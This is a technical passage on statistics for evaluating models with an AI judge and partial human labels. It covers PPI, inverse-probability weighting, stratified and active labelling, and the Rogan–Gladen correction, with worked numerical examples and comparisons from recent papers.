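A developer who doesn't know how the labelled items were chosen can sometimes detect a bad sample from the data, but can't use the data to confirm that the sample is good. Song and colleagues recommend comparing the known features of labelled and unlabelled items. With an AI judge, the developer can also compare the judge's scores, which cover every item. In the half-and-half scheme, half of the labelled answers are hard, against 30% of the full set, a difference that would be obvious if difficulty had been recorded. The judge's pass rate is a weaker clue. It would be about 0.805 on the labelled answers and 0.847 overall, and with 300 labels a standard test would detect that difference only about half the time.

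Both comparisons can miss non-random selection. In an earlier example with 300 labelled answers, the measured error was 27/300 = 0.09 and the PPI estimate was 0.695. Suppose the graders had replaced 30 of the answers that the judge passed with others that were easier to grade, matching each on topic, length and the judge's verdict. If 15 of the original 30 were wrong but only 3 of the replacements were, the measured error would fall to 15/300 = 0.05 and the estimate would rise to 0.735. The labelled sample would have the same topics, lengths and judge verdicts as before. Only the human labels would differ, and the rest of the population has no human labels to compare them with.

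Song and colleagues also advise reporting the human-only average next to the PPI estimate. This is good practice, but it isn't an independent check on the sample, because the gap between the two depends only on the judge's scores and so repeats the comparison of scores. In the swapping example, the human-only average rises from 0.71 to 0.75, but the gap between the two estimates stays at 0.015.

A developer can test the doubtful labels for bias by drawing some of the unlabelled items at random, having humans label them, and comparing the judge's average error on the new labels with its average error on the old ones. In the difficulty example, the average error over 100 new labels has a standard deviation of nearly four points, so the test would detect only a large bias. A developer who can afford many more new labels might as well use those and discard the old ones.

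It is much easier to draw the sample properly and keep a record of the draw. Before anyone labels anything, the developer can fix the list of items, store the judge's scores along with the model version, prompt and settings, and shuffle the list with a published random seed. Humans then label from the top. Anyone with the list and the seed can repeat the shuffle and confirm that the labelled items came first. Because the order is random, if the money runs out after 220 of the 300 planned labels, those 220 are still a random sample, as long as the decision to stop did not depend on the results.

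The record should also identify the labels the developer used to build or choose the judge, and include how many of the selected items never got a label and why. That count is needed because a seed can prove that the selection was random, but not that people graded every selected item.

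## Labelling some items more often than others at known rates

The plain PPI formula is unbiased when every item has an equal chance of being labelled, but a developer can also label some items more often than others. The estimate stays unbiased if the developer knows every item's labelling probability, keeps each one above zero, and divides the judge's error on each labelled item by that item's probability.

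### The weighted rectifier

With N items in total, the weighted rectifier is

(1/N) × (sum of e/π over the labelled items).

A labelled item with π = 0.02 counts 50 times, because on average only one in 50 such items gets a label. The estimate is still the raw judge average minus the rectifier, and this estimator is the augmented inverse-probability weighting described earlier. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses it, and *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

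The proof takes two lines. As before, S is 1 for a labelled item and 0 otherwise, so it averages π over repeated draws.

1. For any one item, the expectation of S × e/π is π × e/π = e.
2. The expectation of the weighted rectifier is therefore the average of e over all N items, which is the true average judge error.

The labelling probability π cancels separately for each item, so it can correlate with the judge's errors in any way without biasing the estimate. This removes the bias that unequal labelling caused in the plain formula.

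In the difficulty example, labelling 150 of the 7,000 easy answers and 150 of the 3,000 hard ones gave an unweighted estimate of 0.692, when the truth was 0.75. Weighting by 1/π counts each labelled easy answer 46.7 times (π = 150/7,000) and each labelled hard answer 20 times (π = 150/3,000). On average, the errors in the easy sample add up to 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, or 70 after weighting, and those in the hard sample add up to 150 × 0.30 = 45, or 900 after weighting. The expected rectifier is therefore 970/10,000 = 0.097, and the estimate centres on 0.847 − 0.097 = 0.75.

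The same formula works for the safety team that had reviewed only flagged conversations. Suppose the team reads a random half of the 1,196 flagged conversations and a random 1% of the 98,804 unflagged ones. It finds about 98 false alarms, which count twice each, and about ten missed harmful conversations, which count 100 times each. The expected rectifier is (196 − 1,000)/100,000 = −0.00804, and the estimate centres on the true rate of 0.020.

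### How many labels each group should get

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Fisch, Maynez and colleagues divide the items into groups, called strata, before anyone labels them. They apply PPI within each stratum and average the results, weighting each by the size of its stratum. When the quantity being estimated is an average and the judge has scored every item, this gives the same estimate as the weighted rectifier. The method helps most when the judge's errors differ between strata, as they do between easy and hard questions.

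If a stratum holds a share W of the items, the judge's errors on those items have standard deviation σ, and humans label n of them, the stratum adds about W²σ²/n to the variance of the rectifier. For a fixed total number of labels, the sum of these terms is smallest when n is proportional to W × σ, so the developer should take more labels from large strata and from strata where the judge's errors vary a lot.

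In the difficulty example, σ is about 0.223 for easy answers and 0.557 for hard ones. The products W × σ are 0.156 and 0.167, so the best split of 300 labels is about 145 easy and 155 hard.

| Labelling scheme | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error of the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | about 210 | about 90 | 0.0220 |
| Proportional strata | 210 | 90 | 0.0207 |
| Best allocation | 145 | 155 | 0.0187 |
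| Poor allocation | 250 | 50 | 0.0256 |

Fixing the sample at 90 hard answers and 210 others removes the noise that comes from drawing too many or too few hard ones. Moving more of the labels to hard answers reduces the noise further, and a uniform sample would need about 418 labels to match that precision. The half-and-half scheme is almost the best choice when weights are used, although it was badly biased without them. It also lowers the standard error of the estimate for hard answers alone from 5.9 percentage points with 90 labels to 4.5 with 150.

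The developer has to guess σ from an earlier evaluation or a pilot. A bad guess does not bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate noisier than uniform sampling would, as the last row shows. Proportional allocation is safer. Fisch and colleagues prove that, when estimating an average, their stratified method has no more variance in large samples than PPI++ without strata.

The developer can also stratify by the judge's verdicts, which are available even when nobody has recorded difficulty. Sampling the answers the judge passed and the answers it failed in proportion to their numbers gives a standard error of 0.0209.

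The safety team's 1,586 labels give an estimated harm rate with a standard error of about 0.0031, nearly all of which comes from the unflagged conversations. Under the rule, the best allocation would put only about 70 of those labels on flagged conversations, for a standard error of about 0.0026. Even a uniform sample would do better than the team's scheme, at 0.0027. Reading many flagged conversations may be worthwhile for finding and removing harm, but it does little to make the estimated harm rate more precise.

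### Labelling the items the judge is unsure about

Active statistical inference, the method of Zrnic and Candès, sets a separate labelling probability for each item. A computer decides at random whether to request each label, using that item's probability, so the total number of labels meets the budget only on average. For a fixed set of items, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) × (sum of e² × (1/π − 1) over all N items).

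π should therefore be high for items with large errors and can be low for items the judge scores correctly. The errors aren't known beforehand, so the method estimates their size. If a judge gives probability p that an answer is correct, Zrnic and Candès measure its uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, and label items with probability proportional to this number. For numerical scores, they train a second model on past data to predict the size of the error.

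For pass/fail verdicts, labelling in direct proportion to this uncertainty makes the labelling rates vary too much between items. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* gives the best rule for an average, which is to make π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. The squared error of a pass/fail verdict is either 0 or 1, so under this rule π is proportional to the square root of the chance of a mistake.

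Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of being wrong on each of 8,000 answers and a 40% chance on each of the other 2,000, and its stated probabilities reflect this. Labelling in proportion to uncertainty makes each answer in the second group eight times as likely to be labelled as each answer in the first. With 300 labels on average, the standard error is 0.0197, the same as under uniform sampling with π = 0.03. The two standard errors always match when π is proportional to the expected squared error, because the gain on uncertain items cancels the loss on confident ones. If π is instead proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, the ratio drops to 2.8 and the standard error falls to 0.0173.

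Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels that a human-only estimate would need. Part of that saving comes from using predictions, which ordinary PPI also does, so the gain from choosing which items to label is smaller.

They also describe a sequential version, which goes through the items one at a time and updates the predictor as labels arrive. This is consistent with the rule against tuning the judge on its own test labels, as long as the developer fixes each item's score and labelling probability before seeing that item's label. Step 1 of the proof then still holds for each item, given everything that came before it.

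### Confident mistakes and very small probabilities

An item with π = 0 is never labeled, so the rectifier cannot correct the judge's error on it. Suppose the judge assigns 100% confidence to its verdicts on 2,000 of 10,000 answers, and the developer therefore labels none of them. If the judge wrongly passes 200 of these answers, the estimate is too high by 200/10,000 = 0.02, no matter how many other answers the developer labels. Those labels cannot reveal the error because they all come from answers where the judge's confidence was below 100%.

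A tiny labeling probability avoids this bias but can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the judge is nearly certain about 8,000 of the answers and wrongly passes 80 of them, and the developer labels each of the 8,000 with probability 0.001. The labels have a 92% chance of including none of the 80 mistakes, in which case the estimate is 0.008 too high and the developer would report an interval that is too narrow. If they include one, that mistake counts 1,000 times and adds 0.1 to the rectifier, so the estimate is 0.092 too low. The estimate is right on average, but these answers alone give it a standard error of 0.028. Raising the probability to 0.01 would require about 72 more labels and cut that standard error to 0.009.

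*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes high variance in one of its comparisons to extreme labelling probabilities, and stresses that a model's uncertainty is difficult to measure. A simple protection is to choose some of the items to label uniformly at random. If half of the labels are assigned this way, every item's labelling probability π is at least half of what it would be under uniform sampling, so the variance is at most about twice that of a fully uniform sample, even if the judge's confidence is completely misleading.

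### When the probabilities have to be estimated

Often nobody chose the labelling probabilities. In an earlier example, the developer sent 300 random answers to graders, who skipped a third of the 90 hard ones, and the plain estimate rose to 0.773. If the developer has recorded difficulty, they can estimate each answer's labelling probability, π, from the response rates. Graders labelled all 210 easy answers in the sample, so π for easy answers equals the sampling rate of 0.03. They labelled only 60 of the 90 hard ones, so π for hard answers is 0.02. Weighting each labelled answer by 1/π gives an expected rectifier of (210 × 0.01/0.03 + 60 × 0.30/0.02)/10,000 = 0.097 and an estimate of 0.75.

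This works only if the graders' decision to skip an answer depended on its difficulty and not on anything else related to the judge's error. Statisticians call labels missing at random when the chance of a label depends only on recorded features, even if that chance varies a great deal. Uniform sampling meets a stronger condition, called missing completely at random.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, develop weighted PPI for labels that are missing at random, with known or estimated probabilities. They require overlap, which means that every kind of item has some chance of being labelled (positivity) and none is certain to be. In one of their examples, a social media company labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. If the other accounts have no chance of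 selection, overlap fails, and weighting cannot recover the rate for the whole platform.

Zou and colleagues also distinguish between the averages over all items, over the unlabelled items and over the labelled items, which can differ when some items are labelled more often than others. In the safety team's case, the harm rate is 0.020 in all conversations, about 0.015 in the unread ones, and about 0.32 in the ones the team read, because the team read half of the flagged conversations. The rate in the unread conversations matters if the team has removed the harmful conversations it found and wants to know how much harm is left. To estimate that rate, Zou and colleagues weight each labelled item by (1 − π)/π instead of 1/π.

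Weighting by estimated labelling rates can give a more precise result than weighting by the known rate π. In an earlier example, a uniform sample of 300 happened to contain 98 hard answers instead of the expected 90, and the estimate was about 0.742. If the developer replaces the known π of 0.03 with the observed rates, 98/3,000 for hard answers and 202/7,000 for easy ones, the extra hard answers no longer shift the estimate, and it returns to about 0.75. The standard error is then close to that of proportional stratified sampling, although the developer drew a simple random sample.

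A doubly robust estimator adds a second safeguard because it needs only one of its two models to be right. The developer estimates the labelling probability π from recorded features, uses labelled items to learn a correction to the judge's scores, and then applies the weighted rectifier to the corrected scores. Song and colleagues point out that plain PPI is not doubly robust when labelling depends on the features, because it sets π to n/N for every item.

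Suppose the developer labels equal numbers of easy and hard answers but wrongly sets π to 0.03 for both. If they know that the judge scores easy answers 0.01 too high and hard ones 0.30 too high, the corrected scores average 0.847 − 0.097 = 0.75. The remaining errors average zero in each group, so the wrong weights add no bias. If the estimates of π and of the judge's errors are both somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if corrected scores are 0.05 too high on hard answers and the estimated π for those answers is 25% too large, the bias is 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 0.01 on hard answers and 0.003 overall.

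### Labels borrowed from another population

Sometimes the labelled items come from a different population, such as last year's exam. Covariate-shift weights correct for a change in the mix of items. If 30% of the old answers are hard and 60% of the new ones are, each labelled hard answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each easy one a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. If the judge's mean error is 0.01 on easy answers and 0.30 on hard ones, the weights change its estimated mean error from 0.097 on the old exam to 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.184 on the new one.

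These weights assume that the judge's average error on a hard answer is the same in both years. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) states a stronger assumption, that only the mix of features may differ between the two populations and everything else must have the same distribution given the features. Changing the judge would violate this. Changing the model under evaluation probably would too if the features describe only the questions, because the new model may make different kinds of mistakes. If the developer adds details of each answer to the features, the assumption becomes more believable. But as the features become more detailed, more of the new answers have no close match among the old ones, and then overlap fails.

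Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study a setting with both problems: the target population has no labels, and the labels in the source population cover only selected cases. They want to know how well a medical prediction model would work in a new hospital, when the old hospital knows test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Their doubly robust estimator needs four assumptions:

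- selection for testing depends only on recorded features;
- patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both hospitals;
- every kind of patient at the old hospital has some chance of being tested;
- no kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

The first two are untestable with the data such an evaluator has.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the truth. The estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source hospital's. A method that corrected only for the difference in patients overestimated the prediction error, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on patients' features. With real test results, they could show that the methods disagreed but not which one was right, because nobody knew the results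 of tests that doctors had not ordered.

*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where one part of the target population has no labels. In one test, image classifiers classify pictures of clothing, half upright and half rotated by 20 degrees. Each classifier's error rate in each half may have shifted from a reference value, and the goal is to estimate the average of the two shifts. The paper measures the shifts in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an error rate p, and assumes that their squares add up to at most 0.5².

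If all the labels come from upright pictures, a shift of +0.5 on rotated pictures and a shift of −0.5 produce exactly the same data. The average shift is +0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them, however many upright pictures are labelled. With 100 labels split equally between upright and rotated pictures, the worst-case expected error was below 0.24 for all three classifiers. This is only slightly better than 0.25, but the error would keep falling with more labels.

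An AI judge's pass/fail verdicts have the same limitation. If humans label only easy answers in the difficulty example, they learn that 90% of those are correct, but the hard 30% could have any accuracy from 0 to 1, so the overall accuracy lies between 0.63 and 0.93. If the developer assumes that the judge's mean error on hard answers is between 0 and 0.40, the range narrows to 0.72 to 0.84. This narrowing depends entirely on the assumption, which only labels on hard answers could test.

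### When labelling depends on the unseen label

None of these methods can correct a sample in which an item's chance of being labeled depends on its true label, even after accounting for the recorded features. Suppose graders receive 120 hard answers that the judge passed, 60 correct and 60 wrong. Wrong answers take longer to grade, so the graders finish 40 of the correct ones and only 20 of the wrong ones. The developer sees 60 labels, a third of them "wrong", although half of the 120 answers are wrong.

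Suppose instead that 80 of the 120 answers are correct and 40 are wrong, and that the graders finish half of each kind. The developer again sees 40 correct answers and 20 wrong. The data are identical, so no formula that uses only the data can give the right answer in both cases. A doubly robust estimator does not help, because it estimates its correction to the judge's scores from the same 60 labels, and its labelling model can be fitted only to the fact that half of the answers got a label.

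Song and colleagues' biased estimates from the housing data fit this argument. Ulichney and Coston added an unrecorded variable that affected both the outcome and an item's chance of being labeled, and all the estimators they compared became more biased as its influence grew. Their own estimator did comparatively well when the influence was mild or moderate, so the corrections may still help.

The developer can solve the problem by making the unknown probability known. If graders skip 30 of 300 random answers, the developer can draw 10 of the 30 at random and pay a senior grader to label all 10, however long it takes. Each skipped answer had a one-in-three chance of being drawn, so π for each of the 10 is 0.03/3 = 0.01. Its error therefore counts 100 times, compared with about 33 times for each of the 270 answers the graders labeled. The estimate is then unbiased regardless of why the graders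 skipped those answers.

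## Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity instead

Developers often have old labels from an earlier model or exam but no budget for new ones. For pass/fail verdicts, another correction can sometimes use those old labels. It treats the judge like a medical test with known error rates and calculates the true pass rate that would produce the observed share of passes.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

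Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge's pass rate p is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often.

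In the exam example, Se is 0.95, Sp is 0.60 and J is 0.55. Correcting the raw judge average of 0.785 gives (0.785 − 0.40)/0.55 = 0.70, which is the true accuracy. In practice, the developer estimates both rates from human labels. In the sample of 300, the judge passed 202 of the 213 answers that the experts passed and failed 49 of the 87 that the experts failed, so the corrected estimate is about 0.68, compared with 0.695 from PPI.

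If the labels are a random draw from the target population, errors that depend on difficulty or authorship do not bias this method in large samples. Se and Sp are then averages over the same mixture of answers that produced p, so the equation holds even if the judge makes more errors on some kinds of answers than on others. In small samples the method is somewhat biased because it divides by an estimate of J. PPI has no such division and is exactly unbiased.

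### Labels with a different share of correct answers

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rogan–Gladen because it can stay valid when the labelled and evaluated items differ. When the exam model improved from 0.70 to 0.80, the raw judge average rose to 0.84, and subtracting the old rectifier gave 0.755. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gave (0.84 − 0.40)/0.55 = 0.80.

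Labelled sets are expensive, so developers collect them once and keep them, while new answers arrive in batches of varying quality. The share of correct answers may therefore differ between the labelled set and a new batch. But Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's chances of passing a correct answer and of passing an incorrect one stay the same. They justify this by noting that developers normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets.

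They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Half of the evaluated answers were correct, and they varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. These settings determine the expected estimates at 25% and 75%.

| Method | What must stay the same | Labelled set 25% correct | Labelled set 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only average | Share of correct answers | 0.25 | 0.75 |
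| PPI | Mean judge error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Translating each verdict | Share correct among passed and among failed answers | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the same prediction by comparing Rogan–Gladen with its own method, which uses human labels to calibrate a judge's graded scores. Rogan–Gladen's bias averaged less than 0.007 in absolute value, while the calibration method's bias ran from −0.14 when 30% of the calibration labels were positive to +0.14 when 70% were. The paper calls this an advantage of Rogan–Gladen, but finds that its own method needs far fewer labels when the two sets match.

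The same assumption can correct a sample that graders have distorted. Suppose graders receive 300 random exam answers and grade all 210 correct ones but only half of the 90 incorrect ones. The human-only average rises from 0.70 to 0.82. The judge's measured mean error falls from 0.085 to 0.029, so PPI gives 0.756. The Rogan–Gladen estimate still centres on about 0.70, because losing half of the incorrect answers at random does not change the share of them that the judge passes. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the data alone cannot correct such a sample, because the Rogan–Gladen correction also relies on the assumption that graders skip answers because they are incorrect, and not because of anything else that affects the judge's verdict.

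Lee and colleagues also tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The method reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they drew the labelled 10% at random from the same comparisons that they evaluated. PPI is also unbiased under that design, so the test supports the correction but not the claim about shifted data. The simulation does not test the assumption either, because it fixes the judge's error rates in advance.

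### Precision when the labels are a random draw

Chen and colleagues compare the methods when the items to be labeled are chosen at random. They prove that, for any judge better than chance, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, with equality only if the judge is perfect. PPI++, which adds a tuning weight, lowers the variance further, to the minimum possible for pass/fail verdicts.

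When the judge has scored every answer and n of them have labels, the variance of PPI is about Var(e)/n. The variance of Rogan–Gladen is about

(θ × Se × (1 − Se) + (1 − θ) × Sp × (1 − Sp)) / (n × J²).

With 300 labels in the exam example, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points for PPI, 2.6 for the human-only average and 3.4 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen would need about 700 labels to match PPI. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method beats human labels alone only in some conditions. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 for it to do so, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct.

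Rogan–Gladen is noisier because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of sampled answers that were correct, 71%, which is already an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the sample is random. Leaving out that share also protects the method when the labelled set has an unrepresentative share of correct answers.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 items, of which 1% to 10% had human labels. They kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, as the Rogan–Gladen correction requires for transfer. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With 1% of items labelled, the correction also had considerable bias.

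They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random 10% as labelled. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a win rate had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. An interval 0.76 wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer. These judges were weak, with J as low as 0.14.

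The two papers' mathematical results are compatible. Chen and colleagues assume a random draw and leave shifts between the two sets to future work, while Lee and colleagues accept the higher variance in exchange for protection against one kind of shift. They disagree about which problem an evaluator should expect, and the answer depends on whether a judge's error rates carry over to new items.

### When the error rates carry over

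Fiedler shows that when the labels come from another population, the two methods differ by only one factor. Both start with the average human label in the old set and add the change in the judge's pass rate. PPI adds the change as it is, while Rogan–Gladen first divides it by J. Dividing by J is correct if the error rates are constant, because a real gain of 10 points in the exam example moves the pass rate by only 5.5. But if the pass rate changed because the judge treats the new answers differently, some or all of the change is not real, and dividing by J makes it larger.

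The table applies error rates and rectifiers from one set to another, using large-sample values.

| Labels from | Items evaluated | Truth | Raw judge average | PPI, old rectifier | Rogan–Gladen, old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam model before update | Exam model after update | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.755 | 0.80 |
| 70% easy, 30% hard | Hard only | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| The same mix, harsh judge | Hard only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
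| Model B | Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The second row uses the earlier difficulty example. Over the full mix, the judge passes 96% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones. On hard answers alone, those rates are 87.5% and 58%, so the assumption of Lee and colleagues is false here. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still close, partly because most of the increase in the mean error, from 0.097 to 0.30, occurs because there are more incorrect answers for the judge to pass, and the formula accounts for that. The changes in the two error rates also partly cancel, since the judge fails more correct answers, which lowers the pass rate, and passes more incorrect ones, which raises it.

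That cancellation is luck, and it doesn't happen in the third row, which uses the harsh judge from the same example. This judge passes 90% of correct answers over the full mix but only 50% of correct answers to hard questions. It also passes a smaller share of incorrect answers when the questions are hard. Both changes lower the pass rate, and Rogan–Gladen treats the drop as a large fall in accuracy, so its estimate of 0.14 is further from the truth than the raw average. Judges without an answer key often reject correct answers to hard questions, so this case is at least as realistic as the second row.

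In the last row, models A and B are both right 60% of the time. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of B's answers and wrongly fails 7%. Its sensitivity on B is then about 0.88, its specificity 0.875 and J about 0.76. The judge passes 70% of A's answers and 58% of B's, and this 12-point difference is entirely due to its errors. PPI with B's rectifier overestimates A's accuracy by 0.12. Rogan–Gladen with B's sensitivity and specificity overestimates it by 0.12/0.76, or about 0.16. Whenever two populations have the same true average, a transferred Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger error than a transferred PPI estimate, by a factor of 1/J.

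Fiedler gives a general formula for the bias in large samples. Write ΔSe for the judge's sensitivity on the evaluated items minus its sensitivity on the labelled ones, and ΔSp for the same difference in specificity. The bias is

(θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp) / J,

where θ is the true rate in the evaluated items and J belongs to the labelled ones. A developer cannot calculate this without labels on the evaluated items, and with those labels there would be no need to transfer anything.

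### Separate error rates for separate groups

Lee and colleagues note that a judge may also respond to features such as an answer's length. They suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. This weakens the assumption, because the error rates only need to be stable within each group. In the difficulty example, using the rates for hard answers gives the correct value, (0.70 − 0.583)/(0.875 − 0.583) = 0.40.

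The resulting estimate would be noisy, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for PPI on the same labels. This is because J is only 0.29 on hard answers, and a random sample of 300 contains about 36 correct hard answers and 54 incorrect ones.

Crayton (2026) ran into this problem with real responses in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, which asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer looked reliable overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.916. But in samples of 48 responses per prompt, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause.

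The scorer found 11.3 points more unsupported claims with a prompt that confidently asserted that the invented thing existed than with a neutral prompt. The difference was 7.0 points according to a second language model, used as the reference instead of human graders. Applying Rogan–Gladen separately to each prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which Crayton judged too uncertain to use. Subtracting each prompt's mean error, estimated from the same samples, as PPI does, would give 3.0 points.

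### Fiedler's comparison of two models

Fiedler tested the transfer between models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Fiedler gave each judge a model's reasoning without its final answer letter, and the judge classified whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so he could check every estimate.

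He randomly assigned a third of the questions in each subject to a labelled set and used the rest as the test set. Shared Rogan–Gladen applied the error rates from Qwen's labelled answers to both models, as a developer might do when comparing a new model with an old one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as shared Rogan–Gladen, split between the two models, and per-model Rogan–Gladen used twice that total. The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

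| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw judge gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Per-model Rogan–Gladen | Per-model PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
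| Law, Mistral | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Engineering, Mistral | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The judge's raw scores therefore put Gemma 3 well behind Qwen, when Gemma 3 was ahead. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction increased the error, giving a 95% interval for the difference of −0.493 to −0.194, so a developer relying on it would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

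When two models share error rates, the specificity cancels in the subtraction, so every estimated gap in the column is the raw gap divided by J. Mistral's J on Qwen's biology answers was 0.38, so the estimated gap is −0.127/0.38, or about −0.33. As long as J is positive, shared Rogan–Gladen therefore cannot reverse the order of the judge's raw scores. A pooled rectifier also leaves the order unchanged, but it does not widen the gap.

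Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology the check clearly showed a difference, with J at 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. In maths the difference was small enough to be due to chance with both judges, yet shared Rogan–Gladen still gave intervals that excluded the true gap. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing then saves much less labelling.

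Per-model Rogan–Gladen avoided the confident error but gave the developer very little information. Its interval for biology with Mistral ran from −0.635 to +0.528. In Fiedler's simulations, where the true gap was 0.05, PPI++ stayed close to its intended coverage even when J was low or differed between the models.

### Whether the miss in biology contradicts unbiasedness

In biology, PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overstated its size. With Mistral as the judge, its interval was 0.059 to 0.237, which excluded the true gap of 0.048. With twice as many labels, the estimate was 0.142 and the interval was 0.090 to 0.195, so its lower end was even further from the true gap.

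Fiedler's appendix shows that the labelled questions were a random third of each subject, so the condition for PPI holds. Choosing the tuning weight from the same labels can introduce a small bias, but nothing close to 0.09. However, unbiasedness describes the average over many random splits, and Fiedler made only one split per subject. He calculated the intervals with a bootstrap that resampled questions within the labelled and test sets but never redrew the split.

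Because this judge is so weak, PPI++ gives its verdicts on Gemma 3 little weight, and the estimate stays close to the average true label in the labelled set. PPI++ estimated 0.807 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.766 on the test questions, and 0.658 for Qwen, compared with 0.718. Most likely, the labelled third happened to suit Gemma 3 better than the test questions did, and Qwen worse. The results with the other judge and the larger label budget are not independent evidence, because they used the same split. Across the four subjects, 13 of the 16 PPI++ intervals contained the true gap, and the three that missed it were all in biology.

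Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. With the larger label budget, the error was about 3.5 times the standard error implied by the interval. Part of this comes from Fiedler defining the truth as the average over the test questions, which are themselves a random sample. The bootstrap interval does not fully account for the resulting noise. Including it would increase the standard error by up to about 22%, which leaves an error of roughly three standard errors. An error that large should rarely occur by chance, even among four subjects.

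The result therefore doesn't contradict unbiasedness, but it is a reason to doubt that the interval was wide enough. Repeating the random split many times would test bias and interval width separately. Chen and colleagues did this with their 1,000 splits of the Chatbot Arena votes, and PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as intended for every pair of models and both judges.

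### Assuming bounds on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between using old error rates and estimating new ones from scratch. Maximum likelihood finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, this estimate has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. Shen and colleagues add limits on the judge's error rates, such as a sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95, which rule out some combinations and reduce the variance.

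The limits could come from related tasks, which would bring back the transfer problem. In the revised version of the paper, Shen and colleagues instead estimate them from the same human labels that the method uses elsewhere. On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe replies, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Applying the method within groups of items reduced it by more than 30% in some cases with few labels. The estimates had a small bias, but their lower variance outweighed it.

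Wrong limits cause a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which the developer fixes both error rates at single values. With few labels, slightly wrong values can still beat PPI++ because they reduce noise so much, but with enough labels PPI++ always does better. Their proof does not cover ranges or limits estimated from the same labels.

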